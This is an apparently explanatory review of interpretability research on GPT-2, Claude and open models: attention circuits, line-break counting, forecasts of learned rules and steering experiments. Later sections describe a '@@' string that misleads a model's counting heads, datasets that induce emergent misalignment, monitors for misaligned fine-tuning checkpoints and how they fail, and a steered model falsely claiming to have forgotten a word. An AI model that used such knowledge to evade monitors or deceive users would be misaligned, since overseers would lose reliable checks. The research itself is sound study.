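GPT-2 small nearly always prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this preference to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They found these heads by replacing one head's output at a time with its output on a similar sentence about three unrelated people, and measuring how much the preference for "Mary" weakened.

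They describe the circuit as a short procedure. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to make a final group of heads attend less to both mentions of "John". The final group copies the name it attends to most, which is now "Mary".

The procedure works only if one name is repeated and the other isn't. Wang and colleagues therefore added a sentence that repeats the other name. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, the added sentence is "Mary had a good day", and the model must then name the person John gives a bottle of milk to. The right answer is still "Mary". Any extra sentence might cause errors, so they also tested versions in which the added sentence was about John.

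| Middle sentence | Wrong name preferred | Average probability of the right name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 49% |
| About the giver (John) | 0.4% | 59% |
| About the receiver (Mary) | 23.4% | 36% |

The middle row shows that the extra sentence did no harm by itself. But the model failed less often than the procedure as described predicts. If the model discarded every repeated name, it would have no reason to prefer either one and should be wrong about half the time, yet it still preferred the right name in three cases out of four. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens in these sentences, and that someone could have found the weakness without the circuit, given enough effort.

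The percentages show only which of the two names the model prefers, and it may rate a third word as more likely than both. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for GPT-2 small on ordinary sentences of this kind, presumably because it uses a stricter measure.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, later examined why the model handles such sentences as well as it does. They reported a success rate of about 89% on sentences with both names repeated, although they seem to have calculated this from an average difference in scores rather than by counting correct answers. They also ran the circuit by itself, replacing everything outside it with averages. The circuit should have failed on these sentences, but it did better than the whole model.

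The isolated circuit gets the answer right because of how researchers isolate it. They cut away the other connections, which leaves the second "John" as the only word with a route to the heads that detect repetition. The isolated circuit can't detect the second "Mary", so it always directs attention away from "John". In the whole model, one of the heads that should direct attention away from "John" divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". When Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit again on the new sentences, they found all the same heads, with extra connections. Someone who relied on the isolated circuit would have predicted no failure, so the useful prediction came from the simple written description of the procedure.

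### Spans of years that run backwards

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two digits above 32 make a sensible continuation. They scored the model by

total probability of later years − total probability of the start year and earlier years

This averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences, and the model's most likely answer was always valid. In the circuit, attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in the last four layers make larger numbers more likely.

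If the same circuit became active in a sentence that called for a smaller number, it would give wrong answers. Hanna and colleagues tested this with "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" and with spans of years BC, which count down. GPT-2 small predicted larger numbers in both cases, and the circuit accounted for more than 90% of this behaviour. The paper charts the probabilities but gives no error rate.

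This is weaker evidence of a successful prediction than the repeated names. Hanna and colleagues were testing how widely the circuit applies, and don't say that they expected these failures. A person might also have guessed the result without knowing about the circuit, because GPT-2 small tends to continue even a short random list of years with a larger one. And the circuit stayed inactive on "1732 is smaller than 17", where it would have helped, and the model repeated "32". So knowing what the circuit does was not enough to predict which sentences would activate it.

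### How Claude 3.5 Haiku detects the end of a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. Each line ends with a newline, a character that starts the next line, and a language model has to predict it like any other token. A person can see the edge of the page, but the model receives a list of token numbers that doesn't include the length of each word or the line width.

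In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. In their main prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters, so a newline has to come first. In a companion prompt, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits.

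The team first trained probes to look for the count, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities the model tracks. They then used an attribution graph to find features for the position in the line, the line width and the space remaining. Many of these looked like vague "newline" features in examples of ordinary text. Their roles became clear only when the team tested them on prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

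Ten features represent the current position, each active over a range that overlaps with others. At the word "called", a feature for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65 were both active. The team also averaged the model's activations at each position from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The curve is an example of a manifold, a smooth curve or surface, and resembles the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J's representations of numbers.

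Attention heads in the first two layers build up the count. At the start of a line, each head attends to the last newline. After a certain number of tokens it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens instead. Because tokens average about four characters, where a head attends gives a rough idea of the position:

estimate while the head attends to the newline = 4 × s

estimate once the newline is out of range = 4 × (s + r)

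Here s is the number of tokens for which the head keeps attending to the newline, and r is the number of tokens its attention can cover after that. A correction then adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. One head has an s of about 4 and an r of up to 8, so its two estimates are about 16 and 48 characters. No single head is precise, but the heads switch at different points and their sum is fairly accurate. Probes reading the count after the second layer were typically wrong by about five characters.

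The model measures line width similarly, by counting the characters between one newline and the next, and stores the result at the newline. Gurnee and colleagues did not find out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

Other heads, which the team call boundary heads, compare the count with the width. An attention head attends strongly to an earlier token when a list of numbers computed from the current token points in much the same direction as a list computed from the earlier one. A boundary head rotates the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. It therefore attends most strongly to the newline when

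line width − current count ≈ the head's offset

The model needs several boundary heads with different offsets because one is not enough. The first head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, but the sum of three heads' outputs distinguishes the two cases.

The model's decision to break the line also depends on the next word. The most influential feature in the graph is active only when the next word would not fit. Its two largest inputs are a feature that detects the approaching end of the line and one that promotes "aluminum". So the model represents a likely next word before it determines whether a newline should come first, much as the larger Qwen3 models represent "accountant" before they choose "an".

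The model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary distinguished the places that needed a newline from other places with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Intervention tests support this account. The researchers could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the count in the main prompt with the average activations for a different count. Deleting the six dimensions that represent the count had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline.

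### A marker from code listings

This explains an ability people already knew the model had. Gurnee and colleagues then looked at what the counting heads do in a wider range of text to see whether the mechanism had a weakness.

Some of these heads normally attend from one newline to the newline before it. In certain texts, they attended to the string "@@" instead. This string appears in the output of Git, a program that developers use to keep track of changes to code. A listing of changes marks each changed section with a line that begins like this:

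@@ -14,30 +31,24 @@

The numbers show where the section belongs in the old and new versions of the file, and a piece of the code can follow them on the same line. In such a listing, it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the newline.

In ordinary prose, "@@" has no such meaning. But if the heads respond to the string itself, they should attend to it there too, and the model should misjudge where the line ends. To test this, the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. Before the change, the model gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Afterward, the heads divided their attention between the previous newline and the "@@", and the model no longer reliably predicted the newline.

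Any nonsense in the middle of a sentence might have had this effect, so the team inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions, half of them a single character repeated. Most lowered the probability of a newline moderately, but a newline usually remained the most likely next token. Repeated characters did not clearly lower the probability more than pairs of different characters did.

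Six other strings disrupted the prediction substantially: ">>", "}}", ";|", "||", a pair of backticks, and a backtick followed by a comma. Most look like code fragments or separators. Across all the strings, those that drew more of the counting heads' attention tended to change the newline's probability more.

The effect also appeared when the team asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Adding "@@" to one piece could change the answer, whichever order the options came in. The answer seemed to depend only on the length of the part after the "@@". When that part was longer than the other piece, the model chose the other piece as shorter. Gurnee and colleagues compare strings like "@@" to visual illusions, such as the arrowheads that make one of two equal lines look longer, but don't claim the causes are the same.

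### How much does the "@@" result establish?

This is one of the clearest cases of an internal finding leading researchers to a new behaviour. They saw the heads attend to "@@" in code listings, predicted that the string would cause trouble in prose, and confirmed this with a natural-input test. Few people would have thought of this string just from knowing that the model breaks lines well. Repeating a name, by contrast, is a fairly obvious way to confuse a model that has to choose between two names.

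Unlike Wang and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues did not measure an error rate over many sentences. Their result comes from one model and mainly from one prompt. They tested all 180 control strings in that prompt, so the controls show that "@@" is unusual among strings but not that it has the same effect in many texts. A stronger test would insert "@@" into a few hundred passages of different widths and count the missed line breaks.

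The researchers also don't say how many other behaviours of the counting heads they examined before finding this one. They predicted only "@@". They found the other six strings through the control, an ordinary test that anyone could have run without looking inside the model. That test would also have revealed "@@", but someone would first have needed a reason to suspect that two stray characters could disrupt a line break.

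The general claim, that strings disrupt the count by distracting the heads, rests on a correlation. Strings such as "}}" and "||" suggest code or a table, where line breaks follow different rules, so they might change the model's prediction by some other route and attract the counting heads as a side effect. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by stopping the heads from attending to "@@" and checking whether the newline becomes likely again. Gurnee and colleagues report no such experiment. They show that the attention and the output changed, but not what count or width the model computed.

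In the direct comparisons of length, the model measured only the text after the "@@". The proposed mechanism, a count that restarts at the "@@", explains this better than a change in the expected type of document would. The evidence for that mechanism is still weaker than the evidence that "@@" disrupted this prompt.

### Looking for the same count in open models

Several groups have looked for the counting curve in models with public weights. The closest reproduction is by Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech, in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026). They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged. They also trained a probe at each layer to read the number of characters since the last newline, and scored its fit on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

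| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Layer with the best probe | Fit of that probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (range for the family) | 18 | 0.491 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (range for the family) | 6 | 0.363 |

The models that did well also had a smooth curve along which positions appear in order, as in Haiku. GPT-2's curve was much less regular. Size doesn't explain the difference, because even the largest GPT-2 model scored 19.7%, far below the smaller Pythia 410M. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matters more, particularly how much wrapped text it contained.

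The results differ from Anthropic's in two main ways. In Haiku, a probe could read the count almost perfectly after the second layer, with a fit of 0.985. In the open models, the best layer for a probe was never one of the first two. Haiku's curve also needed six dimensions. In most of the open models, three dimensions captured most of the variation, and the next three showed a less consistent pattern.

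Part of this disagreement may come from the experimental design. Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths, but here every line had the same width. If the width never changes, the number of characters so far also gives the number remaining, so a probe can't show which the model represents. In Haiku, features for the end of the line appear about a third of the way through the model. A probe that detected similar features in an open model would do best in a later layer, even if the model had counted the characters earlier.

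The table also shows that a model needs more than a readable count to predict line breaks well. The probe fitted Pythia 160M slightly better than Pythia 410M, although the smaller model got far fewer newlines right. Gemma 3 4B seems to show the reverse. Its model family predicts newlines well, but a simple probe reads its count poorly. The count may have a shape that this kind of probe can't capture, or the model may use a different method.

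Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* gives more direct evidence that the counting curve and the line-breaking skill are linked. Chaudhari trained a small model to break lines at a fixed width, and the curve appeared during training at about the same time as accurate line breaks.

Other models may use similar curves for quantities unrelated to line width. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for them in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. The average representations of bracket nesting depth and table column lay mostly along one dimension, while those of code indentation needed two or three. Bassi and Tomar found no orderly curve for the size of a number, measured in digits.

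They also measured how much attention heads rearrange these shapes, as the boundary heads do in Haiku:

twist = 1 − (correlation between the distances before and after the head's transformation)

A score of 0 means the head leaves the relative distances unchanged. The highest score for indentation was 0.803 in Qwen3 4B but only 0.214 and 0.331 in the two Gemma models, even though they represented indentation just as readably. In Qwen3 4B, the heads that rearranged indentation kept its levels in order, as Haiku's boundary heads do with the count, but the heads that rearranged number sizes did not keep the sizes in order. So a high score alone doesn't show that a model uses Haiku's method.

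Bassi and Tomar tested whether removing parts of the activations made a quantity harder for a probe to read, but not whether it changed the model's output. Neither they nor Sinii and Balagansky inserted "@@" into a prompt, so the reproductions support the counting curve in several model families but leave the illusion untested outside Haiku. Testing it would take little work, because Gurnee and colleagues have published attribution graphs of a line-break prompt for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. If the explanation is right, "@@" should mislead only models whose counting heads attend to it.

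## Can internal measurements forecast behaviour before anyone tests it?

Gurnee and colleagues' prediction about "@@" came true, but it concerned one string in one model, and a single success can be luck. Researchers have to make many forecasts by a fixed rule and count the errors to learn how reliable internal measurements are.

### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. Two different rules fitted every string in the training data:

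counting rule: the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones

nesting rule: the counting rule holds, and at no point have there been more closing brackets than opening ones

The string "(())" satisfies both rules, and "((()" satisfies neither. The string "())(" satisfies the counting rule because it has two brackets of each kind, but it breaks the nesting rule because its third bracket has nothing to close.

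The training data contained no separating strings. The models had one to three layers and differed in their number of heads, weight decay, random starting values and order of training data. All of them judged at least 99% of ordinary test strings correctly, so an ordinary test could not show which rule a model had learned. But on 1,000 separating strings, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them. The rest fell in between.

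The researchers tried to forecast this behaviour using only ordinary strings. They looked at where each head attends at the end of a string, when the model gives its verdict. A bracket is a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing brackets than opening ones. In "())(", only the third bracket is a violation. A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation more attention than every other bracket, or gives every violation less. If at least one head in a model did this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings containing both kinds of bracket, the researchers took this as a sign of the nesting rule. A model that only counts has no obvious reason to track where violations occur.

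Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the separating strings. But about a third of the models that rejected more than half had no such head, so its absence was much less informative than its presence. None of the one-layer models had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule.

To see how much the heads added, Li and colleagues compared this forecast with one based only on the training settings (the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay). They also tried five general attention statistics that don't refer to nesting, such as the largest attention weight. The score in the table is the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

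| Basis of the forecast | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Depth and weight decay largely determined which rule a model learned, so the researchers did not need to look inside a model if they had already seen others with the same settings. The heads became useful when the researchers held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay. The settings then had almost no predictive value, while the heads still gave a fair forecast. The general statistics did slightly better than the heads in both columns, but a program had to learn from labelled models how to use them, whereas the sign based on the heads follows from the definition of nesting.

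Eighteen of the one-layer models accepted separating strings that began with "(" and rejected the rest, although they did not use this rule on ordinary strings. The researchers had not designed the task to produce this behaviour. They found this group by comparing the models' outputs, and could not have found it from the heads, which only help to distinguish nesting from everything else.

### Turning statements into questions

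The researchers repeated the study with 79 larger models trained to turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause, because in the training data these were always the same word. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

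This time the sign was an attention head in the first three layers. On at least 80% of ordinary sentences, the head gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary just before the model wrote the question. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on the new sentences.

Despite that figure, the heads add little to a guess based on how common the main-clause rule was. The paper's numbers imply that 53 of the 79 models favoured the rule, so someone who always guessed it would have been right 67% of the time, compared with 72% for someone who forecast from the heads. The heads do carry some information, since only 8 of the 20 models without one favoured the rule.

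### What happened when the researchers removed the heads' attention patterns?

If a bracket model uses its violation-tracking heads to apply the nesting rule, disabling them should make it accept more separating strings. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens.

The effect of disabling heads depended on their type. Some heads always attend to violations, and models with these heads did become worse at rejecting separating strings. The researchers call the other type sign-matching heads. These attend to violations only when the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise attend to the remaining brackets. Models with sign-matching heads became better at rejecting separating strings. Sign-matching heads were more common in models that followed the nesting rule, even though they made models less likely to follow it. The pattern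 was the same when the researchers disabled one head at a time.

An internal feature can predict a behaviour without causing it if both have a common cause. Li and colleagues give the example of red hair, which genetic studies have linked to how people respond to painkillers. Dyeing someone's hair would not change their response. Sign-matching heads may similarly be a side effect of learning the nesting rule. The researchers also suggest that the heads may malfunction on strings unlike those in the training data, but they did not test either explanation.

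The reversal depends on how the heads are classified. The researchers classified them by what they did on ordinary strings for the main forecast, but by what they did on separating strings for the reversal. By then, a quarter of the sign-matching heads had changed and consistently attended to violations. Under the original classification, removing the attention patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types of head, so the reversal does not apply to the heads as classified for the main forecast. Heads classified on separating strings also predict the nesting rule, but a forecast is less useful once researchers have run the model on those strings.

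In the question-forming models, disabling the predictive heads changed average accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point, so these heads were apparently neither helping nor hurting. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general pattern.

Their experiments also show that ablation on familiar inputs can be misleading. Evening out the attention lowered the bracket models' accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and a model's drop in accuracy on those strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the change on separating strings. The researchers suggest that models may have backup circuits that compensate for a missing part on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones.

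### Forecasting whether an answer is right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which individual answers from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, would still be right after they changed its prompts in ways that should not affect the answers, such as adding typing errors.

The experiments used five tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had at least partly worked out. Depending on the task, the model had to pick out the name that a sentence doesn't repeat, decide whether a price lies in a given range, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions, or follow an instruction to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter.

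For each task, the researchers first located a causal feature. In the city task, this is a small set of directions in the activations that carries the country. A program adjusts the directions until copying their content from one prompt's run into another's changes the answer to match. If the model is answering a question about Paris and receives the content from a run about Tokyo, it should answer "Japan". The copying works like this:

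new activations = (Paris activations outside the chosen directions) + (Tokyo activations along the chosen directions)

They then used the feature in two ways. The first, counterfactual simulation, copies the feature's content from the run being judged into runs on other prompts that the model answered correctly. Suppose the model answered "Japan" to an unusually worded question. If copying the content changes nine out of ten of the other answers to "Japan", the score is 0.9. A high score suggests that the model reached its answer by its usual mechanism, so the answer is probably right. If the score is low, the answer may have come from something else, such as an example earlier in the prompt.

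Value probing, the method that takes less compute, needs no copying once the feature has been found. The researchers train a probe to read the country from the chosen directions and use the probability it gives its top choice as the score. If the probe is unsure, they expect the model's answer to be wrong.

The table compares these methods with two others. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to its answer, and the table shows the best of four versions. The other is a probe that the researchers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

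| Task and change to the prompt | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Confidence | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: written in Chinese | 0.997 | 0.611 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Prices: different currency sign | 0.856 | 0.777 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Cities: all examples from Suriname | 0.931 | 0.652 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple choice: misleading extra option | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
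| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.772 | 0.649 | 0.739 | 0.648 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.860 | 0.846 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than the earlier methods'. Value probing was often no better than the model's own confidence. Unfamiliar prompts matter a lot in these comparisons. For example, the last-token probe scored 0.955 on ordinary price questions but 0.627 when only the currency sign changed.

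Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence depends on knowing the task well. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra and share little except their format, confidence did slightly better. The score of 0.856 for prices also required a rule for finding the answer in the model's reply. When the researchers compared only the opening words of the replies, the score was 0.624, no better than confidence.

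Counterfactual simulation also starts from an answer the model has already given. It predicts whether that answer is correct, not what the model will do. This is useful when checking answers takes a lot of work, but it differs from predicting which rule a model will follow on strings it has never seen. The test also used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, whereas in most of these settings the model was right at least 78% of the time. In normal use, a method with the same score would therefore raise more false alarms for each real error it caught.

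### Does a reliable sign have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues argue that a model's answers can be forecast reliably only from features the model uses to produce them. Li and colleagues, however, found attention heads that forecast a rule without supporting it. The teams made different kinds of forecast, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

Li and colleagues compared many models trained on the same task. If learning the nesting rule usually leaves a particular side effect, that side effect can identify the models that learned the rule, even if it doesn't affect their answers. Huang and colleagues instead compared many inputs to one model. A feature that just happens to appear alongside right answers on ordinary prompts can stop doing so when the currency sign changes, while a feature that produces the answers is more likely to keep indicating whether they are right.

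But some features that strongly affect a model's answer are still poor predictors of whether it will be right. Huang and colleagues found such features in early layers. They suggest that the model computes these features easily in every case and goes wrong later. In the city task, for instance, a model might always represent the city in the question correctly but sometimes retrieve the wrong country. Copying that representation from one run to another would change the answer, but it would look the same before a mistake as before a correct answer.

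The difference between a cause and a side effect matters most to someone who wants to change a model. Someone who disabled sign-matching heads to weaken the nesting rule would strengthen it instead. A side effect is good enough for deciding which of several models to test more thoroughly.

Li and colleagues are satisfied if a sign predicts correctly, which they describe as an instrumentalist view of science. One of them, Naomi Saphra, also co-wrote *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues that correct forecasts are necessary but not sufficient for understanding AI. A researcher can fit a curve to past training runs and predict the next one without knowing what drives the result. Such a curve may fail without warning when the training changes, as the forecast from training settings did when Li and colleagues applied it to unfamiliar settings.

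### Forecasting a trait from the training data

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. They would like to know beforehand whether this will give it an unwanted trait, such as flattering its users. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed forecasting this with persona vectors, directions in the activations that stand for traits. To find one, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then compute

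persona vector = average activations for responses with the trait − average activations for responses without it

The standard procedure does not produce a usable direction for every trait in every model. When it fails, researchers can sometimes use a direction from a related fine-tuned version of the model, according to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026).

To score a training example, they compare the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would have given by itself:

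score = persona vector · (activations for the dataset's answer − activations for the model's own answer)

The dot product counts only the part of the difference along the persona vector. If the dataset's answer measures 5 along the vector and the model's own answer measures 1, the score is 4. If both measure 5, the score is 0, because the model already answers that way and has little to learn from the example. All the activations come from the model before fine-tuning, so researchers can compute the scores without training anything.

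In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested such scores on four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The datasets contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics, each mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 from the answers of fine-tuned models. Researchers connected internal features with the behaviour only later, so those features did not lead to its discovery. A score for a new dataset can still be a forecast if researchers compute it before they train the model.

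Kowal and colleagues ranked the examples in each dataset by score, removed the highest or lowest, and retrained the model. Another language model then rated how "evil" or flattering the retrained model was on a scale from 0 to 100. If the ranking is accurate, removing the highest-scoring examples should weaken the trait, and training on them alone should strengthen it.

The ranking methods compared had both effects, to varying degrees. On the insecure code, for example, training on the full mixture gave an "evil" rating of about 1, while training on a selected part of it gave a rating about ten times as high. Persona-vector scores worked well on the opinions and medical advice, outperforming influence functions, an established method that estimates how each example changes the model's weights and therefore its output. On the mathematical mistakes, persona-vector scores were less reliable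 than influence functions.

Kowal and colleagues show that the persona-vector score is a simplified version of an influence calculation, which may explain this weakness. One of the simplifications leaves out how a change learned from one prompt carries over to another. This omission may matter little when the training examples resemble the test questions, but wrong sums are very different from a question about taking revenge. The persona-vector score is faster to compute, taking 142 seconds for 1,000 examples compared with 1,161 for influence functions. An even simpler version that ignores the model's own answers took 57 seconds.

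The simplest version also did well on real data. Fine-tuning a model on a public collection of conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" rating of 0.8.

These experiments show that the scores can rank training examples usefully. They are weaker evidence that someone could use the scores to forecast how strong a trait will be after training on a new dataset. The experiments mainly compared the scores with other methods of tracing behaviour to training data. Another obvious comparison would be a language model that simply reads the examples and flags harmful ones, particularly for harms as easy to recognise as bad medical advice.

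### Watching for a trait during training

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues used similar directions to follow models during fine-tuning (*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, 2026). They saved 468 checkpoints (copies of a model at different stages of training) from four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned.

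A monitor based on an "evil" persona vector missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. The team's monitor, which used seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, missed 1.8% and wrongly flagged 2.0%. Much of its advantage came from a more flexible way of combining the measurements. With the same simple regression as the persona vector, the seven directions were no better at ranking checkpoints by danger. Seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints even with the flexible method, so the choice of directions also mattered.

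The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% line in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test. It also depends on such tests, because the team fitted it to earlier runs whose behaviour they had already measured. When they applied the flexible version without refitting it to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. After they refitted it with measurements from that model, it missed 16.4% of them.

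## What did researchers see when they turned features up or down?

The forecasts about brackets and fine-tuned models concerned behaviours that the researchers had chosen beforehand. Steering can also lead researchers to behaviour that nobody was looking for. They make one change to the activations and read what the model writes:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

The direction may belong to a single feature, or it may be the difference between two averages, as with a persona vector. A negative strength turns the concept down. Researchers usually make the change at one layer, at every token.

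What a model writes after researchers turn a feature up or down is an induced behaviour, like "Sacramento" in the Dallas study. Nobody can tell from the output alone whether steering exposed an existing tendency or created a new one.

Researchers can check a steering result in several ways. If steering in random directions of the same length produces the same effect, the effect comes from disturbing the model, not from the concept. Researchers can also plot the effect at many steering strengths. An effect that appears at low strengths, where the model otherwise works normally, is more likely to reflect something the model does without steering than one that appears just before the output turns into nonsense. The best test is to find an ordinary prompt that produces the same behaviour in the unaltered model. Failing to find one proves less, because there are always more prompts to try.

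### A model that described itself as a bridge

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The largest had about 34 million features, roughly 65% of which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. One feature responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on text about the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

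The researchers labelled this feature by looking at what activated it, and only then steered with it, on prompts where it was normally inactive. They fixed the feature at a chosen value, which is the same as setting

strength = chosen value − current activity

When researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded activity, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This change in how the model described itself was stranger than mentions of the bridge, which would have been enough to confirm the feature's label. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* introduced the public to a steered version of the model, whose replies kept returning to the bridge.

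The chosen value, ten times the feature's maximum, was far outside the range the researchers had seen on real text, so the result doesn't show that Claude 3 Sonnet had a hidden tendency to think it was a bridge. The experiment supports the feature's label, but mainly for strong activity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the feature is weakly active on other landmarks, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Steering at such a high value can't show what the feature does when it is weakly active.

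Another feature was active on many kinds of mistakes in computer code, such as a misspelled variable name or a division by zero, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. The researchers raised it to three times its maximum on a correct program that added 1 and 2, and the model wrote an error message. They then lowered it to minus five times its maximum on a program with "right" misspelled as "rihgt", and the model gave the answer the program would have produced without the mistake. When they added a marker for a new line of code to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the program correctly. The rewriting surprised them, though they say it depended on details of the prompt.

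Negative values are even further from normal than large positive ones, because the autoencoder never gives a feature an activity below zero. The researchers used a negative value again with a feature that seemed to represent the assistant in a conversation. When they set this feature to minus two times its maximum, the model answered "Who are you?" by calling itself a person who was there to help. A plain prompt could plausibly produce the same answer, though, since people often ask language models to play human characters.

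Templeton and colleagues found one result unnerving. When they raised a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having written it. In one reply it called itself a "deplorable bot" and wrote that it should be removed from the internet. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the model would write racist things in normal use. They compare the experiment to forcing the model to do something it was trained to resist strongly.

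The self-reproach may be closer to the model's ordinary behaviour than the abuse was. A model trained to object to racist text might also object to racist text it has written itself, without needing to detect anything unusual in its activations. Researchers could test this by starting an unaltered model's reply with hateful text and letting it continue. If it then condemned the text, the steering would have led to the self-reproach only by producing text for the model to object to.

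In another experiment, the team asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. A language model can't do this, because the word stays in the conversation, but the model replied that it had. Just before the reply, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the team raised this feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Raising a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer. Either feature can therefore change the reply, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model was conflicted about lying, or that it normally uses the conflict feature to decide whether to tell the truth.

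### How far can researchers turn a feature before the model breaks?

These examples came from a few prompts each. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) reported a larger test on the same model, with 29 features related to social bias and political views. The researchers steered each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and gave the model standard multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, medical knowledge and bias.

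For all 29 features, the model's general knowledge held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that. The researchers hadn't expected the range to be the same for every feature. They measured effects on bias only within that range, where a change in the answers was less likely to come from general damage to the model.

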